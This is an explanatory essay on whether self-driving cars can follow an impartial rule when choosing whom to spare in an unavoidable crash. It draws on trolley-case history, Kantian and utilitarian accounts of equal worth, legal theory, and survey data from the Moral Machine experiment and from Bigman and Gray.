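# Can a self-driving car follow an impartial rule about the value of persons in a crash?

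## What is a crash dilemma, and what would it mean for a car to be impartial?

A self-driving car is a car whose software steers, accelerates and brakes in place of a human driver. SAE International, an association of automotive engineers, grades vehicles from level 0, with no automation, to level 5, where software does all the driving. From level 4 upward, the car no longer needs a person to step in, so its makers decide in advance how it will behave, including in an unavoidable crash. Since the mid-2010s, philosophers, lawyers and psychologists have argued over whether that behaviour may depend on who the people in front of the car are.

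A crash dilemma is a situation in which every manoeuvre open to a self-driving car harms someone or puts someone at serious risk. Suppose the car's brakes fail and it can only stay on course, killing a woman who is crossing the road, or swerve, killing a man at the roadside. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025) presented survey participants with a similar case, also caused by faulty brakes, in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*. The legal scholar Lando Kirchmair (2023) uses a narrower definition in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*. He requires that the harms on each side also be comparable, which excludes easy choices, such as one between bruising a passenger and killing a cyclist.

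One person in the example is a woman and the other is a man. Sex is a personal feature, as are age, body size and social status. The woman is in the car's path and the man is not, so the car must swerve to spare her. Each person's position relative to the car's path is a structural feature, meaning a fact about the situation, as is the number of people in each path. We can tell the two kinds of feature apart by imagining that the man and the woman change places. Their personal features move with them, but the structure stays the same because there is still one person ahead and one to the side.

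Some facts don't fit neatly under either who a person is or where they stand. For example, whether a pedestrian stepped out against a red light is a fact about what they did. Paulo and colleagues suspect that people may give up on impartiality when one of the possible victims caused the danger, but they leave the question to later research.

### What impartiality rules out

Now suppose the makers want the car to be impartial between the woman and the man. The philosopher Bernard Gert defines the term in his encyclopedia entry *Impartiality* (1996, revised 2005). An agent A is impartial toward a group G in a respect R, meaning a kind of action such as marking exams, if and only if nothing A does in that respect depends on which members of G benefit from it or are harmed by it. Paulo and colleagues call this a purely negative relation. It excludes one influence on the choice and leaves everything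 else open, so impartiality in Gert's sense is not a way of deciding.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002) explains that it makes no sense to call someone impartial without adding in what respect (R) and toward whom (G). A teacher may mark every exam without favour and still call on the boys more often in class. For a car, R is the choice of manoeuvre and G is the people a crash might hurt, but somebody has to decide whether G includes the passengers. If the maker leaves them out, the car could be impartial among pedestrians and still run over any of them to save its passengers.

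Gert gives the example of a disgruntled baseball umpire who changes the strike zone every three innings without caring which team gains. He is a bad umpire because he treats like cases differently, but he is impartial between the teams. In the same sense, a car that stayed on course in odd-numbered months and swerved in even-numbered ones would be impartial between the woman and the man. This kind of impartiality doesn't guarantee decent conduct either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a parent who has promised an heirloom to one son but tosses a coin to decide which of two sons gets it. The toss is impartial between the sons, but the parent still wrongs the one who was promised the heirloom.

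In the brake-failure case, impartiality forbids only letting the sex of the two people affect the choice. It does not determine which manoeuvre the car should make. Staying on course kills the woman, but this is impartial as long as the car would also have stayed on course with the man ahead. Tossing a coin would be impartial too. Paulo and colleagues argue that the makers must add a decision rule to select a manoeuvre.

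Impartiality, read strictly, means that no personal feature may count. On a looser reading, morally relevant features may count, and an agent who responds only to those is still impartial. The looser reading has a precedent in John Stuart Mill, who took impartiality, as a duty of justice, to mean responding only to the considerations that ought to bear on the case.

The looser reading allows almost any choice to count as impartial. In an example from Paulo and colleagues, someone could spare a doctor rather than a criminal and call the choice impartial because doctors do society more good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Mill's formula as circular, and the looser reading is circular in the same way: we have to know which differences matter morally before we can use the word "impartial" to exclude any of them. The strict reading avoids this problem, and an engineer could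 apply it without first settling a moral theory. But it also forbids preferring a child of six to a man of ninety, which many people find hard to accept.

The philosopher Brad Hooker distinguishes an impartial rule from a rule that is applied impartially. A car programmed always to spare the younger person, whoever that was, would apply its rule impartially, but the rule itself would favour the young. The debate about cars is mostly about the content of the rule.

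### Where such cases come from

Crash dilemmas are older than self-driving cars. In the first well-known one, from 1915, the German jurist Josef Kohler imagined a driver who can no longer stop his car in time but can still steer. There are people ahead, to the left and to the right, and none of them can get out of the way. Kohler asked whether the law may punish the driver for the death of the person he hits, and answered "certainly not". In 1951 another German criminal lawyer, Hans Welzel, described a freight car that breaks loose on a steep mountain track and speeds toward a standing passenger train. A railway official switches the points and sends it into a siding, where it kills three workers, as he knew it would. Welzel held that the official was not culpable.

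The philosophical debate starts with Philippa Foot's 1967 article on the ethics of abortion. In one of her examples, the driver of a runaway tram can only steer from one track, where five men are working, to another, where one man is working. Most people think he may steer toward the one. Yet most people also think that a surgeon may not kill one patient and use the organs to save five others, although the numbers are the same. Foot explained the difference by arguing that negative duties, such as the duty not to kill, are stronger than positive duties to give aid. The driver will kill somebody whichever track he takes, so he may kill fewer, but the surgeon may not kill one patient in order to aid the others.

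Judith Jarvis Thomson, who published her first paper on the subject in 1976, found a problem with Foot's account. She replaced the driver at the controls with a bystander at the switch. A bystander who does nothing kills nobody, so Foot's account implies that he should not turn the trolley, but most people think he may. They do not think he may push a fat man off a bridge to stop the trolley. Thomson called the difficulty of explaining these verdicts together the trolley problem, in Foot's honour.

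As Kirchmair points out, both philosophers took the right answer to each case as a premise. They were trying to explain those answers consistently, not to find out what the driver should do. Ladd (2021), in *Voitures autonomes, dilemmes moraux et éclipse du politique*, goes further and argues that Foot's tram case is not strictly a moral dilemma and that she never meant it as one.

The lawyers' question also differs from the car maker's. Kohler and Welzel asked whether to punish one person for an act already done. The car maker chooses beforehand, with time to think, for every car that runs the software. Excusing a driver for what he did in half a second is not the same as recommending it, and an answer that seems to clear him whichever way he steers does not help someone choose a direction. Until now, Kirchmair writes, people had to accept the outcome of such crashes as a kind of fate, because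 it came from subconscious reactions.

People who apply the old cases to self-driving cars often miss this. The German government's Ethics Commission on automated driving treated Welzel's freight car as the legal version of the trolley problem, which Kirchmair considers a mistake. In the Moral Machine experiment, an online study published in 2018, members of the public judged what the right thing to do was, which Foot and Thomson had taken as given.

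### Will a car ever face one?

Many engineers think discussing crash dilemmas is pointless because a well-designed car slows down early enough never to face one. The title of a 2016 Techdirt article summarizes this objection, *Engineers Say If Automated Cars Experience 'The Trolley Problem', They've Already Screwed Up*.

David Twohig made the same case more bluntly in August 2026. He called the trolley problem a myth and said that a self-driving car would, in theory, always be able to prevent the accident, according to *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir*, an article on the French motoring site Caradisiac. The site added a sceptical "Vraiment ?" ("Really?"). Twohig is a vehicle engineer with a long career at carmakers. The Intercooler's contributor profile, *David Twohig*, lists him as the former head of the Future Automotive team at Waymo, the robotaxi company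 that grew out of Google's car project. He now works as a consultant, so this is his own view, not Waymo's.

The qualifier "in theory" matters because the claim holds only if brakes never fail and no other road user ever does something too sudden for the car to escape. Waymo's management does not promise that much. Its co-CEO, Tekedra Mawakana, told a technology conference in 2025 that the company plans for "when", not "whether", one of its cars kills someone, as The Daily Dot's *So clearly evil* reported. In January 2026 (the date given in Defant's 2026 *Driverless Cars and Human Error*), a Waymo car struck a child in Santa Monica, California. The child was not badly hurt, and The Autopian's *A Lot Of The Reactions To Waymo AVs Using Human Intervention* mentions a federal investigation. None of this refutes Twohig's narrower point, though, since the car in Santa Monica was not choosing between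 two people.

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich offers a sharper version of the objection. A car moving slowly enough to make a meaningful choice can usually avoid the dilemma, while one moving too fast to avoid it probably lacks the control to choose whom to hit. Brake failure is an exception, since a car without brakes may still be able to steer, but it should be rare. Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, cites another plausible case, in which an oncoming bus veers into the car's lane on a two-lane bridge. The car can brake and collide with the bus, or swerve and hit the side of the bridge.

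Keeling grants, for the sake of argument, that cars will never meet a trolley case, but replies that it does not follow that such cases are irrelevant to the design of cars. That conclusion needs an extra premise, that a type of case is relevant to design only if cars will actually encounter it, and he thinks the premise is false. He compares trolley cases to the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, which describes a gas whose particles take up no space and collide with perfect elasticity. No such gas exists, yet the law describes how pressure, volume and temperature depend on one another in many real gases. An imaginary crash can likewise isolate one property of an act and show whether it makes a moral difference.

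Keeling gives his own example, in which a motorcyclist is skidding toward a crowd on the pavement. The car can brake and let him skid into the crowd, or accelerate into him, killing him and saving everyone else. If avoiding harm were all that mattered, the car would have to ram him. Keeling thinks it plainly does not have to, so something besides the amount of harm must matter.

This is a good reply to the charge of irrelevance, but a limited one. The gas law is accepted because measurements support it, and there is no similar check on a moral verdict about an imaginary motorcyclist. Keeling himself concedes that having cars look up trolley verdicts in a table would fail, partly because it assumes knowledge that a car will not have.

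Real crashes involve risk. The philosophers Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids hold that reasoning about risks is different in kind from reasoning about certain outcomes, and that trolley cases therefore mislead. Keeling answers with the standard model of choice under uncertainty. The software considers several ways the world might be, ω₁ to ωₙ, and has a degree of confidence cr(ωᵢ) in each. An action leads to an outcome xᵢ in each of these worlds, and u(xᵢ) is the moral value of that outcome. A common rule is to pick the action with the highest expected value:

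Σ cr(ωᵢ) · u(xᵢ)

Expected value depends on the probability of each outcome, which is where uncertainty comes in, and on the value assigned to it. Trolley cases are about how to assign that value, and calculating expected value is pointless until someone has decided this.

A car can be partial to one sex even when nobody's death is certain. Suppose staying on course has a 50 per cent chance of killing the woman, and swerving has a 40 per cent chance of killing the man. If each death counts as −1, staying scores −0.5 and swerving −0.4, so the car swerves. If the makers instead count a man's death as −1.5, swerving scores −0.6 and the car stays on course.

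Similar choices arise on an ordinary drive. Keeling notes that several writers, including Himmelreich, look for the moral problem there, for instance in how hard a car should brake near a crossing when a pedestrian might step out. Hard braking protects the pedestrian but puts the passengers and drivers behind at some risk. Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* describes a slightly more serious case, in which a bicycle suddenly enters the lane and the car can hit it or swerve into oncoming traffic. Chris Gerdes, a Stanford engineer, thinks traffic law and how courts interpret it already settle such cases. If he is right, a car could be largely impartial by obeying the law, because rules about lanes and right of way mostly concern where people are and what they are doing.

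Two further critics accept that cars will hurt people but object to what the trolley framing hides. Roff (2018), in *The Folly of Trolleys*, argues that it distracts from design choices that matter far more morally. Streetsblog USA's *The False Trolley Problem at the Heart of the Autonomous Vehicle Debate* (2025) objects that it leads people to accept some number of road deaths when they should be demanding none. This is a fair objection to anyone who offers a crash rule in place of safer streets, but it doesn't justify going without a rule for the crashes that remain.

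How many crash dilemmas will remain is uncertain, but Twohig's argument does not address Kirchmair's point that, with millions of cars and kilometres, even very unlikely situations become likely to occur somewhere. Kirchmair adds that in most of these situations the software compares probabilities of avoiding harm, rather than one certain death with another. A car that braked slightly later for men than for women would be partial on every trip, even if it never faced a choice like the one Kohler imagined.

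## Why does Kantian ethics give every person the same worth?

A car that braked later for men than for women would be partial, but calling it partial does not explain why that is wrong. The best-known explanation comes from the eighteenth-century German philosopher Immanuel Kant, who held that every person has a worth that nothing can replace. Kant never discussed how to choose between two people in the path of a vehicle, so anyone making a Kantian case against deciding whom to spare by their looks has to build it from his general principles, and some of the steps are weaker than others.

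### Two formulas and a distinction

In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant starts from the maxim, the principle on which a person acts. His universal law formula tells us to act only on maxims that we could at the same time will to become laws for everyone. To apply it, we imagine a world in which everyone acts on the maxim as if by a law of nature, and check whether we can still will it.

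A maxim can fail this test in two ways. Suppose a man who needs money adopts the maxim of borrowing it by making a promise to repay that he knows he will not keep. If everyone in need did this, nobody would believe such promises, and he could no longer borrow by making one. The maxim cannot even be thought of as a universal law without contradiction, so acting on it breaches a strict duty.

Kant also considers a comfortable man whose maxim is never to help anyone. Kant admits that a world of such people could exist, but the man cannot will it, because he will sometimes need help himself. He breaches a wide duty, which requires us to make other people's happiness one of our aims but leaves us some choice about how and when to help. Both men want everyone else to follow a general rule while they make an exception for themselves.

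Kant's humanity formula says that we must treat humanity, in ourselves and others, always at the same time as an end and never merely as a means. "Humanity" means the rational capacity to set ends and pursue them. The word "merely" matters because a passenger uses a taxi driver as a means without wronging him. But a man who borrows money on a false promise does wrong the lender, who cannot share the purpose he is being used for. Derek Parfit, a British moral philosopher, took the phrase "ends-in-themselves" to mean, in part, that we must never treat people in ways to which they could not consent, and gave the lying promise as his example (Parfit, 2002).

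Kant's argument for this formula also explains why persons are equal. The things we want have worth only because somebody wants them. If all worth were like that, nothing could support a command that binds people regardless of what they want. Kant then argues that each of us necessarily regards his own existence as an end in itself, and that everyone else does so on the same rational ground. I therefore cannot claim this standing for myself and refuse it to you. Kant calls the claim about everyone else a postulate here and promises the grounds for it in the last section of the book.

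He then imagines a "realm of ends", a community of rational beings under common laws, which we conceive by setting aside their personal differences. Everything in it has either a price or a dignity. Whatever has a price can be replaced by an equivalent, while whatever has dignity is above all price and has no equivalent. Kant gives skill and hard work a market price, and wit and a lively imagination an "affective price", because they please us. Only morality, and humanity so far as it is capable of morality, has dignity. Kant doesn't list good looks, but they fit most naturally with wit, and a surgeon's training fits with skill. Both are worth having, but neither adds to a person's dignity.

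### From equal dignity to a car that ignores looks

To get from the *Groundwork* to a rule for cars, we need an argument like this:

1. A person has dignity because of her humanity, the capacity to set ends and to be moral.
2. Looks, sex, age and status are not part of that capacity.
3. Dignity does not come in degrees, so nobody who has it has more of it than anyone else.
4. To choose a victim by looks is to rank two persons by something that has only a price.
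5. To rank persons in that way is to fail to respect their dignity.

It follows that a car's makers may not let looks influence which person the car hits.

The first premise makes dignity independent of merit. *The dignity of humanity*, by the philosopher Ralf Bader, distinguishes humanity from a good will because all rational beings have humanity but not all of them have a good will. A criminal therefore has the same dignity as a doctor. Newborn babies are a problem for the second premise because they cannot set ends yet. Kantians who want to protect babies have to count the capacity to set ends even before it develops.

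The third premise does not follow from the claim that dignity has no equivalent alone. The Kant scholar Thomas Hill asked whether Kant meant that dignity has its own scale, higher than any price, or that nobody can quantify it at all. If it has a scale, some people might have more dignity than others. Elke Elisabeth Schmidt holds in *Kant on Trolleys and Autonomous Driving* (2022) that no such scale exists, though she does not argue for this at length.

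Bader argues that dignity is a status, not a kind of value. We can trade a value for more of the same value, so even an infinitely high value would protect a person only from being exchanged for things, not for other persons. A status, such as French citizenship, is something a person either has or lacks, and no one who has it has more of it than anyone else. On Bader's reading, having the status of dignity puts a person among those over whom a maxim must be universal. This also helps with a gap in Gert's definition of impartiality, which doesn't specify who belongs to the group G. If everyone with humanity belongs to it, the car's makers cannot leave out the pedestrians or the passengers.

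A critic might find the fourth premise the hardest to defend, because a carmaker could accept that people have equal dignity and still use looks to choose whom the car hits. The carmaker could argue that the two people have exactly equal worth, the car has to hit one of them, and looks will break the tie as well as a coin would.

But a coin has no connection with either person, whereas a tie-breaker based on looks disadvantages the same people in crash after crash because their looks please others less. A driver might choose this way on a whim in a single emergency, while software that does so across a whole fleet creates a standing ranking of persons. This seems a good answer to the carmaker, but it depends on a view about what respect requires that the definition of dignity alone does not supply.

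### Testing "spare the better-looking" and "spare the younger"

The universal law formula does not condemn such rules by itself, which complicates the argument. We can easily conceive of the maxim "when my car must hit one of two people, it will spare the better-looking one" as a universal law. Unlike false promises, which work only while most people keep their promises, this maxim would work just as well if every car followed it.

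Perhaps nobody could will a law that favors better-looking people in a crash. The maker might one day stand in front of a car beside someone better-looking, just as the man who refuses to help may one day need help. But someone may die under any rule for a crash dilemma, so if the maker's fear of being that person were enough to defeat a maxim, it would also defeat deciding by coin toss.

We could ask the maker to forget what he looks like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* counts Kant's procedure among the standpoints that people reach by setting aside their own aims and interests. But even this doesn't rule out the maxim. If either he or another person must die, and he doesn't know which of them looks better, his chance of dying is 1/2 under both the looks rule and a coin toss, so self-interest gives him no reason to prefer the coin. If he remembers that he is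 good-looking, self-interest gives him a reason to prefer the looks rule.

"Spare the younger" passes the test even more easily, because everyone who reaches seventy was once twenty. If people face such crashes equally often at every age, the rule leaves the number of deaths unchanged but moves each person's risk from youth to old age. Someone who thinks about his whole life could will this rule, and might even welcome it, since he could expect to live longer. A man of seventy who has only just come under the rule would see it differently, because he would bear the added risk without having had the protection when he was young.

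Schmidt met similar difficulties when she tested maxims for the trolley case. She found no obvious contradiction in the maxim of leaving the switch alone so as not to kill one person, and no convincing contradiction in the opposite maxim. The latter conflicts with the ban on killing innocent people, but appealing to that ban would be circular, because the test is supposed to explain why the ban holds. Schmidt concludes that Kant's way of testing maxims has serious problems.

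Another weakness is that a very narrow maxim can pass the universal law test. The blog post *Maxims and Morally Relevant Descriptions* (2010) quotes Parfit's example of a thief who takes a woman's wallet while she is wearing white, eating strawberries and finishing Spinoza's *Ethics*. If the thief's maxim is to steal in exactly those circumstances, he can will it as a universal law, because the circumstances will almost never recur. This is less of a problem for self-driving cars, because a manufacturer needs rules that cover many crashes, so its maxims are likely to be broad enough to test.

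Parfit (2004) argued in *What we could rationally will* that the traditional Kantian formulas do not adequately condemn racism or exploitation. His revised formula permits acts that are allowed by principles whose universal acceptance everyone could rationally will. A handsome carmaker can no longer approve a rule that favors good-looking people in a crash just because it benefits him. Plain-looking people must also be able to will the rule, though they would be giving up their lives for little more than other people's pleasure in looking at a face.

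The revised formula is less clear about age. Parfit does not reduce rationality to self-interest, so people can have reason to will a principle that is bad for them. A man of ninety might accept that a child of six has far more life to lose, but he might also reply that his own life is all he has. The formula alone does not settle which reason is stronger.

Kant relied less on the universal law formula than its fame suggests. In a note to his translation of the *Groundwork*, Allen Wood points out that in the later *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797) only the duty of beneficence rests on universal law. Kant derives the other fifteen ethical duties he lists there from the humanity formula. Relying mainly on the humanity formula for cars would therefore be consistent with his practice.

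### Whom to save when not everyone can be saved

An obvious objection to applying the humanity formula to crashes is that the formula is best known for its ban on using people, and a car that hits a pedestrian usually does not use him. If a car with failed brakes swerves to spare a woman and kills a man at the roadside, it does not use the man to save her, because she would have been just as safe if he had not been there. By contrast, someone who pushes the fat man off the bridge uses him, because his body stops the trolley.

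Many Kantians accept that a bystander who turns the trolley toward one man does not use him as a means. *Kantian Trolleyology* (Kahn 2024) examines six Kantian approaches to the trolley problem. One is Samuel Kerstein's, in which the ban on using people has "no implications" for the bystander's choice. Pauline Kleingeld also holds that the bystander does not use the man, and Schmidt concedes the point. By the same reasoning, a car that hits the plain-looking man because of his looks no more uses him as a means to the other person's survival than if it had chosen him by a coin toss.

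The other half of the formula requires us always to treat people as ends. Schmidt reads the two halves together, holding that we also treat someone merely as a means when we deny him the respect his dignity calls for. Kahn replies that Kant keeps the two halves separate, since someone who is indifferent to another person does not use him but still fails to treat him as an end.

This dispute matters for cars because Kahn also argues that Kant's narrow, or strict, duties come from the ban on using people, and his wide duties from the requirement to treat them as ends. If so, a car that chose between people by their looks might breach only a wide duty, which leaves some latitude. A Kantian would then have a reason to oppose choosing by looks, but perhaps not a strict prohibition against it.

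In the *Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant recognises duties of respect alongside duties of love. He holds that contempt, which denies someone the respect owed to every human being, is always contrary to duty, even toward a vicious man. A person can show contempt for someone without using him. A rule under which people die because they are plain-looking seems a fair example of contempt. That would make the prohibition on such a rule strict, although this conclusion depends on an argument about contempt.

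The objector may still complain that respect does not determine whom we should save. Schmidt describes a yacht at sea, with five people in distress fifty miles to the north and ten people fifty miles to the south. She thinks Kant would permit the captain to go either way, though other Kantians dispute whether the number of people matters. If there were one person on each side, respect would not determine whom the captain should save.

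Paul Guyer has tried to find more guidance in Kant. He reads the humanity formula as a requirement to preserve as many instances of humanity as possible, and supports this with a passage on Cato's suicide in Kant's lectures on ethics. Kahn objects that students wrote up those lecture notes and that the passage can be interpreted in other ways. He adds that Guyer's reading seems to permit pushing the fat man off the bridge. Even if Guyer is right, his reading would not help the captain choose between one person and another.

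Still, a principle can rule out some reasons for saving a person without determining whom to save. Kant's formulas apply to maxims, and the same movement can follow from different maxims. The captain may sail north because the wind is better or because a coin came up heads. It would be wrong to sail north because the person in the south is ugly, even though the boat's course would be the same. The objector is right that respect for dignity, like impartiality in Gert's sense, does not give the makers a decision rule, but it does not follow that they may use any rule they like.

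### A different route, through law

So far the argument has depended on disputed readings of Kant's ethics, and most people who share the road with a self-driving car are not Kantians. The philosopher Ava Thomas Wright avoids part of this problem by starting from Kant's theory of law, the Doctrine of Right, the first part of the *Metaphysics of Morals*. *Rightful Machines* (Wright, 2022) relies on Kant's distinction between duties of right, which others may enforce, and duties of virtue, which they may not. Someone who honours a contract only because he fears a lawsuit has fully met his duty of right. Wright therefore doesn't need to settle whether a machine can act from a moral motive.

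An action is right, in this legal sense, if it can coexist with everyone's freedom under a universal law. Freedom means not being constrained by another person's choice, and everyone has a right to it simply by being human. Kant thought this right includes innate equality, which means that nobody may impose more obligations on others than they can impose on him.

Wright explains that law is needed because reason alone cannot fix exactly what each person's rights are in every case. One person may sincerely believe that a car wrongs a man on the pavement by swerving into him, while another believes it wrongs the people ahead by staying on course. Since they are equals, neither has the authority to impose an answer on the other. Kant thought such disputes would arise even among people determined to act perfectly ethically, because they would still have no judge with authority to decide between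 them.

Kant's solution was a public authority with a legislature, courts and an executive. It has the right to bind people because it acts for their united will, and people cannot wrong themselves by what they decide about themselves. Once a legitimate authority has settled a dispute about rights, its decision takes precedence over private ethical opinion. Wright calls this the priority of right.

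Suppose you are on the bridge and believe you ought to push the large man to save five people. The law has settled that nobody may make him die to help others, so you must leave him alone whatever your ethical opinion. The trolley driver's problem is harder. Wright argues that the driver has a legal duty not to kill the one person on the side track and another to drive safely, which protects the five ahead. Because the law has not settled which duty prevails, Wright lets the driver follow the ethical principle of minimising rights violations.

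The makers have to rely partly on ethics only until the law resolves the conflict between duties. *Rightful Machines and Dilemmas*, an earlier version of the argument, explains that an authority cannot rightfully enforce two contradictory duties, because nobody could consent to being punished whatever they did. The law therefore has to revise one of the duties or add a qualification.

For a carmaker, this changes the question from which ethical theory is correct to who has the authority to decide. Engineers who program their own view about whom to spare are settling other people's rights without their agreement, even if that view is reasonable. Wright objects similarly to programming the preferences of a majority.

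The details may therefore vary between countries. One country might require a car with failed brakes to stay in its lane, while another might allow it to swerve if that lowers the total risk of injury. If reason leaves the matter open and each country settles it by legitimate law, a car could follow different rules on either side of a border without wronging anyone.

But these laws get their authority from the equal freedom of the people under them, so a law that denies that equality undermines its own authority. In his 1793 essay on theory and practice, Kant says that a law granting one class of subjects the hereditary privilege of being lords would be unjust, because a whole people could not possibly consent to it. A law that made cars spare people of higher status would be similar. So would a law that favoured good looks, since it would make plain-looking people bear a risk for good-looking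 people that good-looking people would never bear for them.

It is less obvious that every preference for the young denies equality. Wright objects to preferences based on status, gender and body type, and elsewhere to preferences for the young over the old. But a person given lower priority at seventy may have been given higher priority at twenty, so over a lifetime others could bind him no more than he binds them. Wright would need a further argument to show that a legislature may not adopt a rule favoring the young.

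Kant's own views are also a reason for caution, because he believed in innate equality and still argued that women and servants should not vote. A limit on what the law may do does little good if the people who apply it misjudge what equality requires.

### How utilitarian equality differs

Utilitarians, who judge actions or rules by how much welfare they produce, also believe in equality. John Stuart Mill attributed to Jeremy Bentham the saying "everybody to count for one, nobody for more than one". For them, a given amount of pain matters equally whether a duke or his servant feels it. Utilitarians and Kantians would therefore both object to software that counts a man's death as −1.5 and an otherwise similar woman's as −1 just because of their sex.

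Kantians and utilitarians disagree because utilitarians give equal weight to equal amounts of welfare, and two people may have different amounts to lose. Suppose a woman of thirty can expect fifty more good years and a man of seventy-five can expect ten. A utilitarian who gives each year of life the same weight, whoever lives it, would still have the car spare the woman, because she would lose more years. Utilitarians could also favour a surgeon because of the patients she will save. Even looks might count if they affected how happy other people were.

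A car that chose between two people by comparing their welfare would be impartial in Mill's looser sense but not in the strict one, because personal features would still affect the choice through their effects on welfare. A Kantian objects that the car would be ranking the two people by what their survival would produce. The utilitarian can answer that one of them really does stand to lose more, and that it would be odd to ignore this out of respect for persons. A fair-minded Kantian might admit that this answer isn't confused, but it assumes that respecting persons means adding up what is good for them.

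Bader explains the disagreement by distinguishing promoting from respecting. A value is something to promote, so more of it is better. Treating dignity as a value would give us what he calls a "utilitarianism of rights", which would let us violate one person's rights to prevent several violations elsewhere. Bader quotes Robert Nozick's observation that Kant would then have told us to minimise the use of humanity simply as a means. Kant instead told us never to use it that way, even to prevent others from doing so.

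In practice, utilitarians might still support an impartial rule for cars. Without one, the software could misjudge people's ages, people it ranked low might be afraid to cross the road, and companies might sell protection to their customers. *Rightful Machines and Dilemmas* finds a similar overlap in law, treating Mill's principle that society may coerce people only to prevent harm to others as a version of the priority of right. But the utilitarian case for an impartial rule depends on the rule's consequences. If cars could estimate everyone's remaining years accurately and nobody felt threatened, a utilitarian would have much less reason to make the cars ignore age.

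## Whom do people want the car to spare?

Most people judge an imagined crash by intuition, without consciously reasoning from a principle such as dignity or welfare. Psychologists have collected millions of these judgements about self-driving cars, and the results depend heavily on which answers people are allowed to give. People who have to pick a victim tend to save women, the young and those of high status. When they can instead ask the car to ignore these traits, most ask it to ignore sex and status, but many still want it to save the young.

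### The Moral Machine experiment

By far the largest collection of answers to this question comes from a website that opened in June 2016. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions by the site's visitors, who came from 233 countries and territories. Each dilemma had two drawings of a self-driving car that could not avoid killing someone. In one drawing the car stayed on course and killed one group, and in the other it swerved and killed another. Visitors clicked on the outcome they preferred. In one dilemma, staying on course killed two elderly men and an elderly woman who were crossing against the signal, while swerving killed the car's three passengers, a man, a woman and a boy.

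In this forced-choice design, visitors had to pick one group of victims or the other and could not ask for equal treatment. The dilemmas varied nine factors. Four were personal features (sex, age, physical fitness and social status), and three were structural (the number of characters in each group, whether the car had to swerve, and whether the potential victims were passengers or pedestrians). The other two were whether the characters were humans or pets and whether pedestrians were crossing legally.

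Visitors judged 13 dilemmas per session. The software generated one dilemma entirely at random and two about each of six factors (sex, age, fitness, status, species and number). For those twelve, it also randomly chose which group would die if the car did nothing, whether one group was inside the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. There were about 26 million possible combinations, so hardly anyone saw the same dilemma twice.

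A single click therefore tells us little about the visitor's reason. Someone who saves the boy's group in the example may care about his age, about passengers, or about the red signal. Awad and colleagues used conjoint analysis, a method that estimates the weight of each factor from many choices between options that differ in several ways at once. For each factor they calculated an "average marginal component effect". For age it is:

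ΔP = P(car spares a group, if young) − P(car spares a group, if elderly)

Each probability is an average over all combinations of the other factors. The software assigned the signal and the positions at random, so the young crossed illegally about as often as the elderly did. The effects of such factors therefore cancel out in the average, leaving the effect of age.

The gap for age, between the probability that visitors saved the young and the probability that they saved the elderly, was 0.49. If every such dilemma sets a young group against an elderly one, the two probabilities add up to 1, so visitors saved the young about 74.5 per cent of the time and the elderly about 25.5 per cent.

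The gap also doesn't show how many visitors cared about age. Suppose that 49 visitors in 100 always saved the young, and the other 51 ignored age and decided by the signal or the number of people. The 51 would save the young half the time, contributing a gap of zero, and the overall gap would be 0.49 × 1 + 0.51 × 0 = 0.49. The gap would also be 0.49 if every visitor saved the young about three times in four. The same average is therefore consistent with a bare majority wanting the car to ignore age and with nobody wanting that.

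Only the preferences for humans over pets and for more lives over fewer were as strong as the one for the young. Awad and colleagues found weaker but clear preferences for women over men, athletes over large people, and executives over homeless people. They also ranked individual characters by how often visitors spared them compared with an ordinary adult. A baby in a stroller came first, followed by a girl, a boy and a pregnant woman. The girl's chance of survival was 0.15 higher than an adult's. Criminals ranked below dogs, though probably few visitors would have voted for a law requiring cars to spare dogs over criminals.

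Nearly half a million visitors also answered questions about themselves. Their age, education, sex, income, politics and religion made little difference to their choices. Men and women both favoured female characters, for example, though women did so more strongly.

Countries differed more. Awad and colleagues grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents by how similar their scores were on all nine factors, which produced three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and several places that France once governed.

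The preference for sparing the young was strongest in the Southern cluster and much weaker in the Eastern one than elsewhere, so a car that followed local opinion would protect a child more firmly in Colombia (Southern) than in Japan (Eastern). The preference for people of high status followed the same pattern. Visitors from the Southern cluster also favoured women and fit people unusually strongly. Awad and colleagues connect some of these differences with features of each society. Collectivist cultures, which stress respect for older people, had a weaker preference for the young, and people in economically unequal countries treated rich and poor characters more unequally.

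Awad and colleagues acknowledge that visitors chose to come to the site and do not represent their countries, so policymakers should not treat the results as the final word. The drawings also showed visitors exactly who was a child and who would die, which no car on a road would know.

Awad and colleagues defend their data by noting that countries culturally closer to the United States also made choices closer to its own (a correlation of 0.49). Random clicking would not produce this pattern. But a forced choice can reflect real attitudes without showing that people want a car to act on them.

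### What happens when people may ask for equal treatment

Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argued that the Moral Machine could hardly detect a wish for people to be treated equally. If a survey asks only whether the car should kill the man or the woman, someone who thinks the car should ignore sex cannot say so. Bigman and Gray asked readers to imagine a version that made visitors choose between Black and white people. The results might reveal a racial bias, but would not show that people want to share the road with racist cars.

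The researchers tested the objection with samples from the United States and Britain that roughly matched each population in age, sex and ethnicity. After they excluded people who failed attention checks, 2,352 participants remained. They randomly assigned 1,129 of these to a forced choice, such as whether cars should kill men to save women or kill women to save men. The other 1,223 answered the same questions with a third option, treating the lives of both groups equally. Each of the eight questions covered only one factor.

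In the forced-choice group, 87.7 per cent saved women. In the other group, which could choose equal treatment, 97.9 per cent did so. The groups were made up of different people, but random assignment makes them comparable. Most people who would save the woman if they had to choose evidently do not want the car to consider sex at all.

Sex was one of the weaker factors in the Moral Machine, perhaps because visitors could usually decide by the number of people or the crossing signal instead. When Bigman and Gray asked about sex alone, seven times as many people saved women as saved men. Many of them may have chosen by sex only because they had no other basis for choosing.

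Equal treatment was the most common answer to seven of the eight questions. The exception was the question about the number of people, a structural feature, where most respondents wanted the car to save more lives. On age, 77.3 per cent chose equal treatment, about 20 percentage points lower than for sex.

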